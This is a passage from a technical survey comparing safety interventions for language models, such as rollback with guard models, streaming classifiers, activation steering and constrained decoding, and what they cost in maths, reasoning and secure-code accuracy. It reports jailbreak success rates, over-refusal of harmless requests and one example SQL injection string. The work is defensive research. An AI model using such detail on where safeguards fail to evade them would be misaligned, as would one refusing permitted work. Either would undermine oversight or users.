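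CARE, the rollback system by Hu and colleagues, uses a separate guard model to judge the text. In their main tests, CARE hides the latest 40 tokens, checks the text every 20 tokens, and rewrites the hidden tokens up to five times if the guard model flags the text. The rewrite can use any method, including ordinary sampling. Hu and colleagues' own method prompts the model to criticise what it has just written, starting with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized", and adds that criticism to the answer to steer what follows.

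The table compares these options on BeaverTails, a set of prompts for testing safety. Quality is the percentage of answers that a judge model preferred to GPT-4o's.

| Method | Harmful answers (%) | Quality | Waiting tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding on every token | 6.55 | 0.01 | – |
| ARGS on every token | 11.59 | 53.12 | – |
| Rollback, ordinary sampling | 10.06 | 58.34 | 66.15 |
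| Rollback, ARGS | 6.59 | 56.20 | 61.06 |
| Rollback, contrastive decoding | 4.57 | 49.63 | 57.71 |
| Rollback, self-criticism | 4.53 | 55.95 | 57.06 |

Deleting a bad stretch of text and resampling it gave safer and better answers than applying ARGS at every token. Contrastive decoding ruined answers when it ran all the time but was usable when it ran only after the guard flagged a problem. Compared with ordinary resampling, self-criticism lowered quality by 2.4 points but more than halved the share of harmful answers. It also reduced the delay, presumably because its rewrites passed the guard sooner.

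Most of that delay affects every user, because a 40-token buffer delays the first word by 40 tokens even if the guard flags nothing. Only about 17 of the 57 waiting tokens come from rewriting.

A developer willing to make users wait longer should enlarge the buffer rather than allow more retries. With 20-token buffers, more retries stopped reducing the share of harmful answers at about 4.5 percent. Larger buffers with a single retry brought it down to about 1 percent, with a wait of 120 tokens. The direction of a harmful answer is often set well before the guard detects the harm, so a short rollback probably doesn't go back far enough to change it. Quality declined gradually under both approaches.

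Hu and colleagues also tried a less compute-intensive version that rolls back once and then applies contrastive decoding to the rest of the answer without further checks. At full strength, it cut harmful answers to 3.54 percent and the delay to 40 tokens, but quality fell to 45.41.

None of this measures reasoning, because Hu and colleagues ran no mathematics or coding tests. If the guard never flags a maths solution, the solution is unchanged but arrives later. If the guard flags it wrongly, the system deletes up to 40 tokens of working and may insert an apology for a mistake the model didn't make. That apology stays in the input for every later step and could affect the answer.

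### Stopping the answer instead

A streaming classifier also checks the answer as the model writes it, but stops the answer instead of rewriting it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built such a system at Anthropic to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. One classifier checks the prompt, and another estimates at every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

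Permitted text reaches the user exactly as the model wrote it, so reasoning can't get worse the way it does under steering. The drawbacks are wrongful refusals and extra computation. Sharma and colleagues report that refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and running the model took 23.7 percent more computation.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) made the second cost much smaller in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their system first applies a linear probe, a simple formula that reads the activations the main model has already computed, and sends only about 5.5 percent of traffic on to a full classifier. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the extra computation at about 1 percent. This is consistent with the 2026 paper, which reports that the new system needed 3.5 percent as much computation as the earlier design. The earlier design added 23.7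 percent, so the new one would add about 0.8 percent.

The new system flagged 0.05 percent of requests in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues list their version of the earlier design at 0.073 percent, so under more similar conditions the rate fell by about a third, a smaller improvement on refusals than comparing 0.38 with 0.05 percent suggests. These rates include requests that deserved refusal, so the share of harmless requests refused is lower.

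If a model is right 90 percent of the time, wrongly stopping 0.05 percent of its answers at random would lower its accuracy by 0.045 percentage points, a drop too small to detect on any ordinary benchmark. The calculation is the same as for a steering gate that triggers refusals.

As with steering gates, though, false alarms cluster in certain subjects. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the full classifiers did, which is one reason not to refuse requests based on the probe alone. A single odd token could also cut off a long answer, so they average the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens.

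*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false positives, but kept those on work that could serve both research and weapons, including virology and toxicology.

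## What happens to models that reason at length before answering?

Reasoning models write a trace, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. An intervention that acts on the whole trace has many more chances to do damage than in a short solution. With one such method, three reasoning models lost more than two thirds of their correct answers on AIME. Methods that act only near the start of the trace, or only when a monitor flags a problem, have mostly caused little loss in maths scores.

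### How small errors add up

Suppose a solution takes $n$ steps, and each step has an independent chance $\epsilon$ of an error that ruins the answer. The chance of success is

$$(1-\epsilon)^n \approx e^{-\epsilon n}$$

With an error rate of 0.1 percent per step, a 10-step solution succeeds 99 percent of the time and a 1,000-step solution only 37 percent. If the rate were 0.01 percent, the 1,000-step solution would succeed 90 percent of the time.

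Real models may not follow this curve, because they can go back and correct themselves. A model that makes a mistake in 0.1 percent of its steps but corrects nine in ten of those mistakes succeeds 90 percent of the time. An intervention could also do harm by reducing the share of mistakes the model corrects. If that share fell from nine in ten to five in ten, success would fall from 90 to 61 percent, even if the intervention caused no new mistakes.

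Most tokens in a calculation are also hard to change, which is why the KGW watermark lowered Qwen3-32B's AIME score by less than a point. If a typical solution was 10,000 tokens long, the watermark ruined about one answer per 900,000 tokens.

Adding text to a reasoning trace can itself introduce errors. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) used a probe to predict which solutions were going wrong and inserted an extra step into those traces. The insertion corrected 26 of the 90 wrong solutions flagged by the probe, but it also turned 14 right ones wrong. The extra step was meant to improve the reasoning and had nothing to do with safety.

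### Steering throughout the trace

The largest loss of accuracy in a reasoning model comes from AlphaSteer, a method designed to reduce its steering vector to zero on harmless prompts. Sheng and colleagues found that it kept maths scores within three points of the unsteered model's, but they used models that write short solutions. *Self-Guard* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on three Qwen3 models in thinking mode, in which they write a long reasoning trace. The table gives accuracy in percent without and with AlphaSteer.

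| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 73.3 → 20.0 | 89.6 → 73.4 | 54.5 → 30.8 | 65.8 → 60.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.3 → 23.3 | 92.2 → 65.8 | 53.0 → 27.2 | 72.2 → 63.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.0 → 23.3 | 92.8 → 73.4 | 56.6 → 37.9 | 75.6 → 71.2 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, but a fall from 22 right answers to 7 is far too large to be luck. The pattern roughly fits the compounding formula. If errors accumulated at a constant rate per token, these figures would require AIME solutions to be three to seven times as long as MATH-500 solutions, which is possible. Another, simpler possible explanation is that the model was already closer to failing the harder problems.

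Despite this loss, AlphaSteer improved safety very little. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-8B rose from 40.3 to 44.6 percent. One possible cause is that the method spares only the kinds of activation found in its harmless sample, and activations late in a long reasoning trace may be quite different. A faulty set-up could also explain the result, but this seems less likely because the AlphaSteer and *Self-Guard* papers share four authors.

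### Acting in the first few steps

A developer may not need to steer the whole trace, because the model's choice between refusing and complying rarely changes after the beginning. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, cut the traces of four open models at various points and had each model finish eight times from the same cut. If $q$ is the share of those endings that refuse, their measure of indecision is

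$$4q(1-q)$$

A model that refuses 95 percent of the time from a given point scores 0.19. Even with only the first fifth of the trace fixed, the average score was below 0.2, compared with 0.875 for coin flips. A simple classifier could also predict the outcome from the activation at the first token of the trace, with a balanced accuracy of 76 to 88 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Steering the later tokens therefore risks harming the reasoning for little gain in safety.

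*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeThink, which uses a guard model to score each reasoning step from −1 to 1. If the score falls below 0, the program discards the step, inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely" and samples new candidate steps. Intervening only in the first one to three steps was usually enough to keep the rest of the response safe.

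The phrase matters more than the resampling. Under attack, the models were so unlikely to write a safe step that even the safest of 20 candidates in best-of-N selection scored below the threshold. With the phrase in place, two candidates were enough.

The next table shows results, in percentages, averaged over models that reason about images as well as text. MathVista is a test of maths problems that come with figures.

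| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | MathVista accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 63.5 |
| Skip the reasoning | 31.1 | 54.4 |
| Force a very short trace | 31.8 | 53.0 |
| Safety phrase at the start of every trace | 31.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeThink | 5.3 | 63.5 |

SafeThink's loss before rounding was 0.05 points. On attack prompts, it added 0.1 to 0.6 seconds to responses that took 7 to 9 seconds. Ghosal and colleagues did not time it on maths.

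This small loss depends on the guard model almost never flagging a maths problem. When Ri and colleagues raised the threshold from 0 to 0.3, accuracy fell from 65.0 to 61.4 percent on one model and from 64.7 to 60.5 percent on another, while safety barely improved. They chose 0 after seeing these scores, so the reported loss may be slightly too low. MathVista also doesn't measure the effect on harmless questions about dangerous subjects, where false alarms tend to cluster. The other defences they tested that act during generation either changed little or reduced harmful answers by making the model refuse more often, including on harmless requests.

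### Skipping or shortening the reasoning

Some defences aim to prevent unsafe reasoning by leaving little or no room for it. ZeroThink starts the response with an empty thinking section, so the model has to answer at once. LessThink starts it with a fixed statement that the model can answer without much thought. In the MathVista comparison, these two had the worst trade-off between accuracy and safety, since they lowered accuracy by 9 to 11 points and still let through nearly a third of attacks. LessThink lowered the accuracy of one model, Vision-R1, by 17.6 points.

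Skipping the reasoning trace was unlikely to make models much safer. When Ri and colleagues compared four models with thinking on and off, the usual verdict (refuse or comply) stayed the same on 70 to 97 percent of prompts. With thinking on, three of the models tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, and the fourth tended to refuse more. None became better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

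Adding a short phrase lowers scores much less than removing the reasoning. The defence in the table that opens every trace with "Let's think about safety first" lost 2.7 points. *ReasoningGuard* (2025) inserts its phrase partway through the trace, samples several continuations and keeps the one whose attention stays most on the phrase. When Zheng and colleagues ran it on Qwen3-8B, it scored 76.7 percent on AIME and 92.4 on MATH-500, both slightly above the undefended model, though the AIME gain is a single problem. They list HumanEval, a coding test, among their benchmarks but omit it from their results table, so the comparison doesn't show whether an inserted phrase affects coding performance.

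### Steering once for many kinds of harm

A reasoning trace can be harmful even when the model ends by refusing. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that worked through doses of a poison and ways to hide its taste before declining to help. In each of 15 reasoning models, traces were on average more harmful than final answers. A user who can read the trace still gets the dangerous information, which gives developers a reason to steer the model before it starts reasoning.

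Their method uses 20 safety principles, such as preventing physical harm and protecting privacy. For each principle $k$ it stores the average activation for safe and for unsafe examples, along with the direction $v_k$ from unsafe to safe. It then adds only the directions for which the current activation $h$ lies closer to the unsafe average:

$$h' = h + \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{20} \mathbf{1}[h \text{ is closer to unsafe}_k]\; v_k$$

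The program does this once, after the model has read the prompt. The table shows how many of 2,000 test prompts produced an unsafe trace, followed by accuracy in percent, without and with steering.

| Model | Unsafe traces | BigBench-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 551 → 390 | 53.6 → 38.4 | 74.5 → 75.2 | 37.6 → 35.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 354 → 197 | 94.4 → 90.4 | 73.4 → 77.0 | 55.5 → 50.6 |
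| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 237 → 54 | 88.8 → 84.4 | 70.7 → 57.4 | 29.5 → 21.3 |

The three models lost an average of 5.7, 1.8 and 8.6 points across the three ability tests. Li and colleagues emphasise the second model, which kept 97.7 percent of its accuracy. The other two lost much more with the same method, and even the second model lost 4.9 points on MMLU.

Accumulating errors can't easily explain these losses. The method changes the output of the model's last layer at a single position, and the model uses that output only to compute the next token's logits. If the program works as the paper describes, steering can affect the response only through its first token. A different first token might lead the model to write a longer or shorter trace, or to use a different answer format.

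Response length could matter a good deal here, because the generation settings cap every response at 2,048 tokens. If the ability tests used the same limit, a model still reasoning at that point would have received no credit. An opening that shortened the reasoning could then raise the GSM8K score without making the model better at arithmetic. Format problems probably contributed too, since MiMo's steered MMLU score is worse than random guessing.

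When Li and colleagues applied the vector to each of the first eight generated tokens, the 7B DeepSeek model appeared safer than under their standard method, but its text became repetitive or went off topic. The judge model may have rated the text safe only because it no longer contained anything useful to an attacker.

### When safety steering improves maths

Basu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) report in *SAFEMATH* that safety steering made models better at maths. They rewrote about 1,900 GSM8K problems to include crime, abuse or violence without changing the sums. In one, a babysitter steals $200 and spends a quarter of it on lunch and half on drugs, and the model has to work out what is left. With steering, the model answered correctly but wrote "medicines" instead of "drugs".

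The safety vector was derived from pairs of harmful and safe answers. It was added at every layer and token, and each activation was then scaled back to its original length. Accuracy rose on all five models, by 0.05 to 7.4 points, and rose further with a second vector made from right and wrong solutions. The largest gain from safety steering was on a 70-billion-parameter model, which went from 84.5 to 91.8 percent, but a plain safety prompt did just as well there. The same prompt lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77.7 to 49.0 percent, so steering was more dependable than the prompt.

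The improvement may not carry over to ordinary maths. An analysis of which words influenced the answers suggests that steering made the models rely less on the harmful words and more on the numbers. Ordinary problems have no harmful words to ignore, so steering can only leave performance unchanged or reduce it. On the original GSM8K, safety steering changed two of the models' scores by less than a percentage point. A third model, DeepSeekMath, fell from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, which is more than chance would explain. But the same model had solved 86.9 percent of the rewritten problems without steering, so something about the GSM8K test, perhaps the prompt format, was already lowering its score.

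Basu and colleagues also picked the steering strengths that gave the best accuracy and used only problems that take two or three steps. They tested maths-tuned and ordinary instruction-following models, but no long-reasoning models. The results are useful to someone building a homework tutor, but they provide little evidence about reasoning traces of several thousand tokens.

### Is safety training cheaper?

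Developers can instead train a reasoning model to refuse, but this can reduce its performance far more than the lighter interventions do. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen, on 1,000 safety examples of two kinds. One set, DirectRefusal, pairs harmful questions with a short fixed thought and an immediate refusal. The other comes from SafeChain, whose examples contain long reasoning traces.

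Safety training on DirectRefusal cut s1.1's harmful answers from 60.4 to 0.8 percent, but its average accuracy on AIME, GPQA and MATH-500 fell from 63.4 to 32.5 percent. The Qwen model that s1.1 was built from scored 40.8 percent, so ten minutes of safety training on eight GPUs more than erased the gains from reasoning training. DirectRefusal's examples all contain the same brief thought, which may have taught the model to think briefly about everything. Training on SafeChain instead lowered accuracy only to 56.3 percent but left 30.8 percent of answers harmful.

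Newer work suggests that the trade-off between safety and reasoning may be avoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, although Huang and colleagues concluded that it seemed unavoidable. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) describes training a model to represent risk in its activations before it starts reasoning, and reports far fewer successful attacks with no loss of reasoning ability. This fits the finding that the decision to refuse comes early. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, found that training on short or template reasoning makes models about as safe as training on long reasoning. Short examples can still reduce maths performance, however, as DirectRefusal shows.

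Zheng and colleagues tested training and decoding-time methods on the same models, which is the closest thing to a comparison at equal safety. Their own method, Self-Guard, puts a safety reminder before and after the request, then adds a steering vector for the change that the reminder causes in the activations. STAR-1, SafeKey and SafeChain are training methods. HarmBench consists of plainly harmful requests. All figures are percentages for Qwen3-8B.

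| Method | HarmBench attacks that succeeded | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | AIME | MATH-500 | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 35.5 | 40.3 | 73.3 | 92.2 | 53.0 | 72.2 |
| Safety reminder only | 10.5 | 10.4 | 73.3 | 91.0 | 54.0 | 72.4 |
| Self-Guard | 5.0 | 8.0 | 73.3 | 90.2 | 54.5 | 70.8 |
| ReasoningGuard | 3.5 | 8.5 | 76.7 | 92.4 | 59.6 | 73.8 |
| STAR-1 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 70.0 | 90.4 | 56.6 | 68.6 |
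| SafeKey | 0.3 | 12.3 | 66.7 | 90.6 | 53.5 | 71.4 |
| SafeChain | 53.3 | 34.4 | 56.7 | 86.2 | 44.4 | 63.0 |

STAR-1 and SafeKey stopped more of the plain harmful requests, while the decoding-time methods, ReasoningGuard and Self-Guard, stopped more of the disguised ones. Averaged over the four ability tests, the undefended model scored 72.7 percent, ReasoningGuard 75.6, Self-Guard 72.2, STAR-1 71.4 and SafeKey 70.6. The decoding-time methods scored slightly higher than STAR-1 and SafeKey, but not consistently. On Qwen3-14B, STAR-1 and ReasoningGuard both averaged about 76 percent, the same as the undefended model.

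The choice of method matters more than whether it acts during training or generation. With SafeKey, Qwen3-8B solved two fewer AIME problems, but Qwen3-4B's score fell from 73.3 to 33.3 percent, nearly as large a drop as with AlphaSteer. SafeChain made Qwen3-8B both less safe on HarmBench and worse at maths.

Much of the protection in these tests came from the reminder, which needs neither training nor access to the model's activations. On Qwen3-8B, Self-Guard's steering vector halved the remaining HarmBench failures but lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on MATH-500 and 1.6 on MMLU-Pro. ReasoningGuard kept accuracy higher, but it has to generate several continuations for each response, while a trained model answers at its normal speed. For a product with heavy traffic, that extra computation could easily matter more than a point or two of accuracy.

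## What do these interventions cost when a model writes code?

Interventions that make code more secure often break some programs, but they usually increase the share that both work and are secure. A type checker used as a mask did worse, lowering correctness in every setting of a large test because it rejected valid programs that the models tended to write.

Code is a demanding test because one wrong token can stop a program from running. Researchers can also score correctness and security separately, by running the program to check correctness and scanning or attacking it to check security. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies with new experiments, Kadam (2026) found that frontier coding agents' task pass rates were 38 to 44 percentage points higher on functional tests than on security tests.

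### One database query, several outcomes

Suppose a model has to write a Python web page that deletes a user's email address from a database. It can paste the address straight into the command:

`execute("DELETE FROM users WHERE email = '" + email + "'")`

This works for ordinary addresses, but anyone who submits `' OR '1'='1` instead of an address deletes every user. The flaw is called SQL injection. The secure version puts a question mark in the command and passes the address separately:

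`execute("DELETE FROM users WHERE email = ?", (email,))`

Without the comma after `email`, Python's database library treats each character of the address as a separate value and reports an error, so the program is still secure but no longer works.

Insecure code is sometimes incorrect too. The pasted version crashes on the valid address `o'hara@example.com`, because the apostrophe ends the quoted text early. A test with that address would reveal a fault, but the insecure program would pass if the tests used only addresses without apostrophes.

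A program can also be secure because it does nothing. In *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024) gave this task to a version of the CodeGen model that other researchers had trained to write secure code. One of its answers stopped at the query `SELECT ?`, which nobody can exploit but which deletes nothing. Across all tasks, the training had added 18 points to a security score that ignores correctness, but only 3 points to the share of programs that were both secure and correct.

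Fu and colleagues therefore add secure-pass@1, a stricter version of pass@1 that measures the share of programs that pass both the functional tests and a security check, averaged over all tasks. If eight of ten programs work and five of those are secure, pass@1 is 80 percent and secure-pass@1 is 50 percent. The 30-point difference is the share of programs that work but are insecure.

### Forcing secure calls and checks

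CodeGuard+, Fu and colleagues' benchmark, has 91 Python and C/C++ tasks covering 34 types of vulnerability. For each task, they specified phrases that the program must or must not contain. One constraint requires `snprintf`, a C function that limits how much text it writes, instead of `sprintf`, which has no limit. Another requires a check that an index lies inside its array.

The decoder uses beam sampling, which develops several partial programs at once. It blocks tokens that could lead to a forbidden phrase, as a mask does, and forces the next token of a required phrase into some of the programs. It then keeps the most probable programs at each stage of completing those phrases. The table shows the percentage of results in each of three outcomes, without and with the constraints.

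| Model | Works and is secure | Works but is insecure | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2.7B | 33.8 → 51.3 | 27.6 → 9.8 | 38.7 → 39.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 49.9 → 58.5 | 32.3 → 13.7 | 17.8 → 27.8 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 49.0 → 60.9 | 32.7 → 9.0 | 18.4 → 30.2 |

Kadam reports that Llama's pass@1 fell from 82.20 to 72.21 percent. The constraints cut its share of working but insecure programs by 18.5 points. On balance, a little under half of that share became working, secure programs, and the rest became failures. For CodeGen, nearly all of the corresponding reduction became working, secure programs.

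How much the ten-point loss matters to a developer depends on how useful an insecure program would be. For a throwaway script that only its author runs, a working program with a security flaw may be more useful than a broken one. On a public website, the broken program is probably safer, because someone will notice that it doesn't work.

The size of the loss also depends on the baseline. Llama3-8B scored 82.20 percent with beam sampling but 74.37 percent with ordinary sampling, which is closer to what most products use. Compared with ordinary sampling, the constraints lowered correctness by only about 2 points and raised the share of programs that were both secure and working by 12 points. The beam comparison is the better test of the constraints because it keeps the search method the same. It still isn't fully matched, because the constrained decoder could make up to 100 attempts per task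 to get ten programs that met the constraints. If no attempt met them, the task scored zero, so some of the recorded failures are tasks where the decoder found no acceptable program.

The gains also depended on Fu and colleagues knowing which vulnerability each task was designed to provoke when they wrote the constraints. A coding assistant seldom has that information. A required phrase must also appear in the right place, since checking that a pointer is valid is useless after the program has used it. A second method, MuCoLa, revises all the tokens of a program together instead of writing from left to right. It had trouble with details such as the difference between "[" and "(". StarCoder2-3B's pass@1 was 46.1 percent with MuCoLa and 77.6 percent with unconstrained beam sampling.

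Kadam also notes that an independent study found indentation faults in most of the constrained outputs from CodeLlama and Mistral. Python uses indentation to group lines of code, so these faults can stop a program from running. The researchers fixed the indentation with a script before testing, so their scores are for repaired code. A developer who ran the raw output could see a larger loss.

### When a type checker rejects valid programs

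A mask can also enforce the rules of the programming language. TypeScript, a language for web software, gives every value a type, such as number or text, and its compiler rejects programs that mix types incorrectly. About 94 percent of compilation errors in generated TypeScript are type errors, according to *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*. In 2025, Mündler and colleagues built a mask that checks types as the model writes. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes their goal as reducing compilation errors and producing more programs that do what they should.

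The *Alignment Problem* paper tested that mask again on the same six models, using TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. It ran each problem ten times at each of three temperatures. Correctness was lower with the mask in all 24 combinations of model, benchmark and temperature, and the difference was statistically significant in 22. The table gives HumanEval results at the lowest temperature, in percent, without and with the mask.

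| Model | Programs that pass all tests | Programs that compile |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 35.7 → 32.0 | 91.8 → 90.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 70.4 → 67.6 | 98.3 → 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.3 → 72.3 | 98.1 → 90.9 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 50.3 → 46.5 | 92.6 → 94.9 |

Even the share of programs that compiled often fell, partly because the model hit a limit of 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens before finishing. The claim about correctness did not hold in any setting, but the earlier claim about compilation held in some. At the highest temperature, the mask raised CodeLlama's compilation rate from 85.5 to 92.0 percent.

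The paper explains the losses by comparing three sets of programs: those the model is likely to write ($L_M$), those the programming language permits ($L_T$), and those the checker accepts ($L_C$). It defines their alignment as the share of all these programs that belong to all three sets:

$$A = \frac{|L_M \cap L_C \cap L_T|}{|L_M \cup L_C \cup L_T|}$$

The mask hurts performance when the checker rejects valid TypeScript that the model tends to write. In one problem, the model has to count even and odd palindromes, numbers that read the same in both directions. Without a mask, it calls a function named `isPalindrome` and defines it further down. TypeScript allows this, but the checker can't handle it. After the model has written `is`, the mask blocks the rest of the name, and the model writes `isNaN` instead, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program compiles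 but gives the wrong answer. In other runs, the same substitution sent the model into a loop until it ran out of time or tokens.

The checker would have rejected 982 of 4,231 programs (23 percent) that Gemma-2-2B wrote without a mask, even though they all compiled. The theorem that masking does no harm doesn't apply to these programs, because it requires the mask to permit the right answer. With the mask, the model could still write other correct programs, but only in a style it was less likely to use on its own.

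An experiment with TOML, a simple format for settings files, isolates the effect of such gaps. A mask that permitted all valid TOML syntax raised the share of exactly correct files from 31.3 to 48.1 percent for Gemma-2-2B and left Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B at 62.5 percent. The researchers then changed the mask to forbid one feature at a time. Forbidding comments made no difference, but forbidding the optional space before an equals sign (`port= 80` instead of `port = 80`) cut Qwen3-Coder-Next's score to 1.9 percent.

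About 97 percent of Qwen3-Coder-Next's files in that test ran out of time or tokens, most by hitting the 60-second limit. A faster program or a longer limit might have let some of them finish. Qwen2.5-32B scored about the same with the space forbidden as without any mask, so the damage depends heavily on the model.

The researchers also trained two models to write programs the TypeScript checker would accept. On HumanEval, this raised Qwen2.5-32B's score with the mask from 72.3 to 77.6 percent, still below the 82 percent it reached without the mask. For Gemma-2-2B, training closed most of the gap between the masked and unmasked scores, but mainly by lowering the unmasked score from 35.7 to 32.8 percent. This approach also requires retraining, which decoding-time methods are meant to avoid. Extending the checker to cover more of the language seems a better remedy, though *The Alignment Problem*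 notes that some features are hard to check one token at a time.

### Steering towards secure code

Steering needs no task-specific rules. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) built a steering vector from 50 pairs of secure and insecure Python snippets. Their method, SCS-Code, adds the vector at one middle layer for every token, including prompt tokens. They used the same vector for other programming languages. The table gives CodeGuard+ results in percent, without and with steering.

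| Model | Works (pass@1) | Works and is secure (secure-pass@1) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 → 53.1 | 33.0 → 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9 → 78.8 | 49.7 → 52.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.2 → 76.5 | 44.2 → 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 80.3 → 84.4 | 52.8 → 60.3 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 68.1 → 65.7 | 42.1 → 48.2 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 73.0 → 72.9 | 45.5 → 46.4 |

Only CodeLlama clearly lost correctness. It also lost 1.6 points on CWEval, a second benchmark that tests security by running the code, so the loss is probably real. Wendlinger and colleagues say that models specialised for code typically trade correctness for security. Their table shows this for only one of the three such models, CodeLlama. DeepSeek-Coder gained 4 points and StarCoder2 hardly changed.

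One row in the paper's comparison with other methods looks wrong. It lists steered Mistral with a pass@1 of 68.10 percent and a secure-pass@1 of 42.17 percent. These figures are far from those in the main results and almost identical to those for CodeLlama without steering. The error doesn't affect the table above, but it makes the comparison between steering and security training on Mistral unreliable.

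The steering coefficient was a modest 1. Raising it as high as 3 on Llama 3.1 reduced the number of working programs, while the security score that ignores correctness kept rising. Steering away from security also lowered correctness at high strengths, so some of the damage comes from the size of the shift rather than any conflict between secure and working code.

Two interventions achieved perfect security scores on SQL injection tasks but produced very different numbers of working programs. For each task, the researchers generated ten programs and removed duplicates. Steered Llama 3.1 wrote an average of nine distinct programs, all secure, and eight worked. Unsteered StarCoder2, given a comment asking for secure code, wrote an average of 4.5 distinct programs, all secure, but only one worked. Models given this comment often wrote only more comments.

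The same security steering vector didn't help with some other vulnerabilities. On tasks about log injection, in which an attacker inserts false entries into a program's records, nearly all of the programs Llama wrote with steering worked, but none was secure.

Steering and constraints can also work together. On Llama 3.1, CodeGuard+ constraints alone gave a secure-pass@1 of 59.2 percent, steering alone gave 52.9 percent, and the combination gave 61.6 percent. The combination also raised pass@1 from 72.8 percent with constraints alone to 85.9 percent. This gain is surprisingly large, since the steering vector added 3 points by itself. On DeepSeek-Coder, the combination gained less than a point over constraints alone.

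### A second vector for correctness

Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, steered more strongly and only at selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. They selected heads by switching them off one at a time and measuring how much the model's preference for secure code weakened. Steering those heads with a safety vector sharply reduced vulnerabilities in code from Llama 3.1 8B but often made the programs less correct.

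Their remedy, DuoSteer, adds a correctness vector. They built it from pairs of programs that were both secure, of which only one worked, so that the difference between them would reflect correctness alone. At each chosen head, with activation $z$, the method computes

$$z' = z + \alpha_s \frac{v_s}{\sigma} + \alpha_c \frac{v_c}{\sigma}$$

where $v_s$ is the safety vector, $v_c$ is the correctness vector, and $\sigma$ is the normal spread of the activation. Each vector has its own strength and its own list of heads, and a head on only one list gets only that vector. The two lists had few heads in common for most types of vulnerability. A single vector pointing from insecure, broken code to secure, working code did much worse. At moderate to high strengths it collapsed on three of the five vulnerability types they tested.

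Yan and Yao report that DuoSteer lowered the vulnerability rate by 26.9 percent and raised correctness by 7.5 percent on average. Results varied widely by vulnerability type. For unsafe deserialization, where loading stored data can run an attacker's code, the vulnerability rate fell from 64.7 percent to zero, with 94.1 percent of programs judged correct. For cross-site scripting, where a web page runs code that a visitor has submitted, the vulnerability rate fell from 54.9 to 3.9 percent. Here the second vector recovered only part of the correctness lost with the safety vector alone, bringing it to 82.3 percent, compared with 90.2 percent for the unsteered model.

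DuoSteer was still worthwhile, because those figures imply that between 35 and 45 percent of the programs for cross-site scripting were both secure and correct without steering, compared with at least 78 percent with it.

The evidence for better correctness is weaker than the evidence for better security. GPT-4.1 judged whether programs were correct by reading them. It agreed well with a human annotator on a sample of 100 outputs per vulnerability type (a kappa of about 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). But a reader can easily miss a fault like the missing comma in `(email)`, which running the program would reveal. Yan and Yao also ran unit tests, but only three of the five types have them, so GPT-4.1's judgments are the only evidence of correctness for the other two.

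The test sets are small, with 51 questions for four of the types and 70 for the fifth. The correctness loss on cross-site scripting is four questions. Yan and Yao tried five steering strengths and four numbers of heads, and reported the best-performing settings for each type. If they chose those settings by their scores on the test questions, the results have the same selection problem as those for activation capping. For a method with a true accuracy of 80 percent, a score on 51 questions typically varies by about 5.6 points. Chance variation of that size could explain the average gain of 7.5 percent in correctness, but not a drop in the vulnerability rate from 64.7 percent to zero.

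The security result has a different weakness. CodeQL, a program that scans code for known flaws, both labelled the examples used to build the safety vector and scored the steered programs, so steering may have partly taught the model to avoid patterns that CodeQL recognises. The method also needs separate vectors and heads for each type of vulnerability. Using it in a product would require predicting which flaw a request is likely to lead to, or combining several interventions.

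### Help from a small security model

Co-decoding leaves the main model's activations alone and lets a small model trained on secure code suggest tokens. CoSec introduced this in 2024. At each step, the small expert proposes a token $x$, and the program accepts it if

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{B(x)}{S(x)}\right) > a$$

where $B(x)$ is the main model's probability for the token, $S(x)$ is the expert's, and $a$ is usually 0.3. If the token fails this test, the main model picks one instead.

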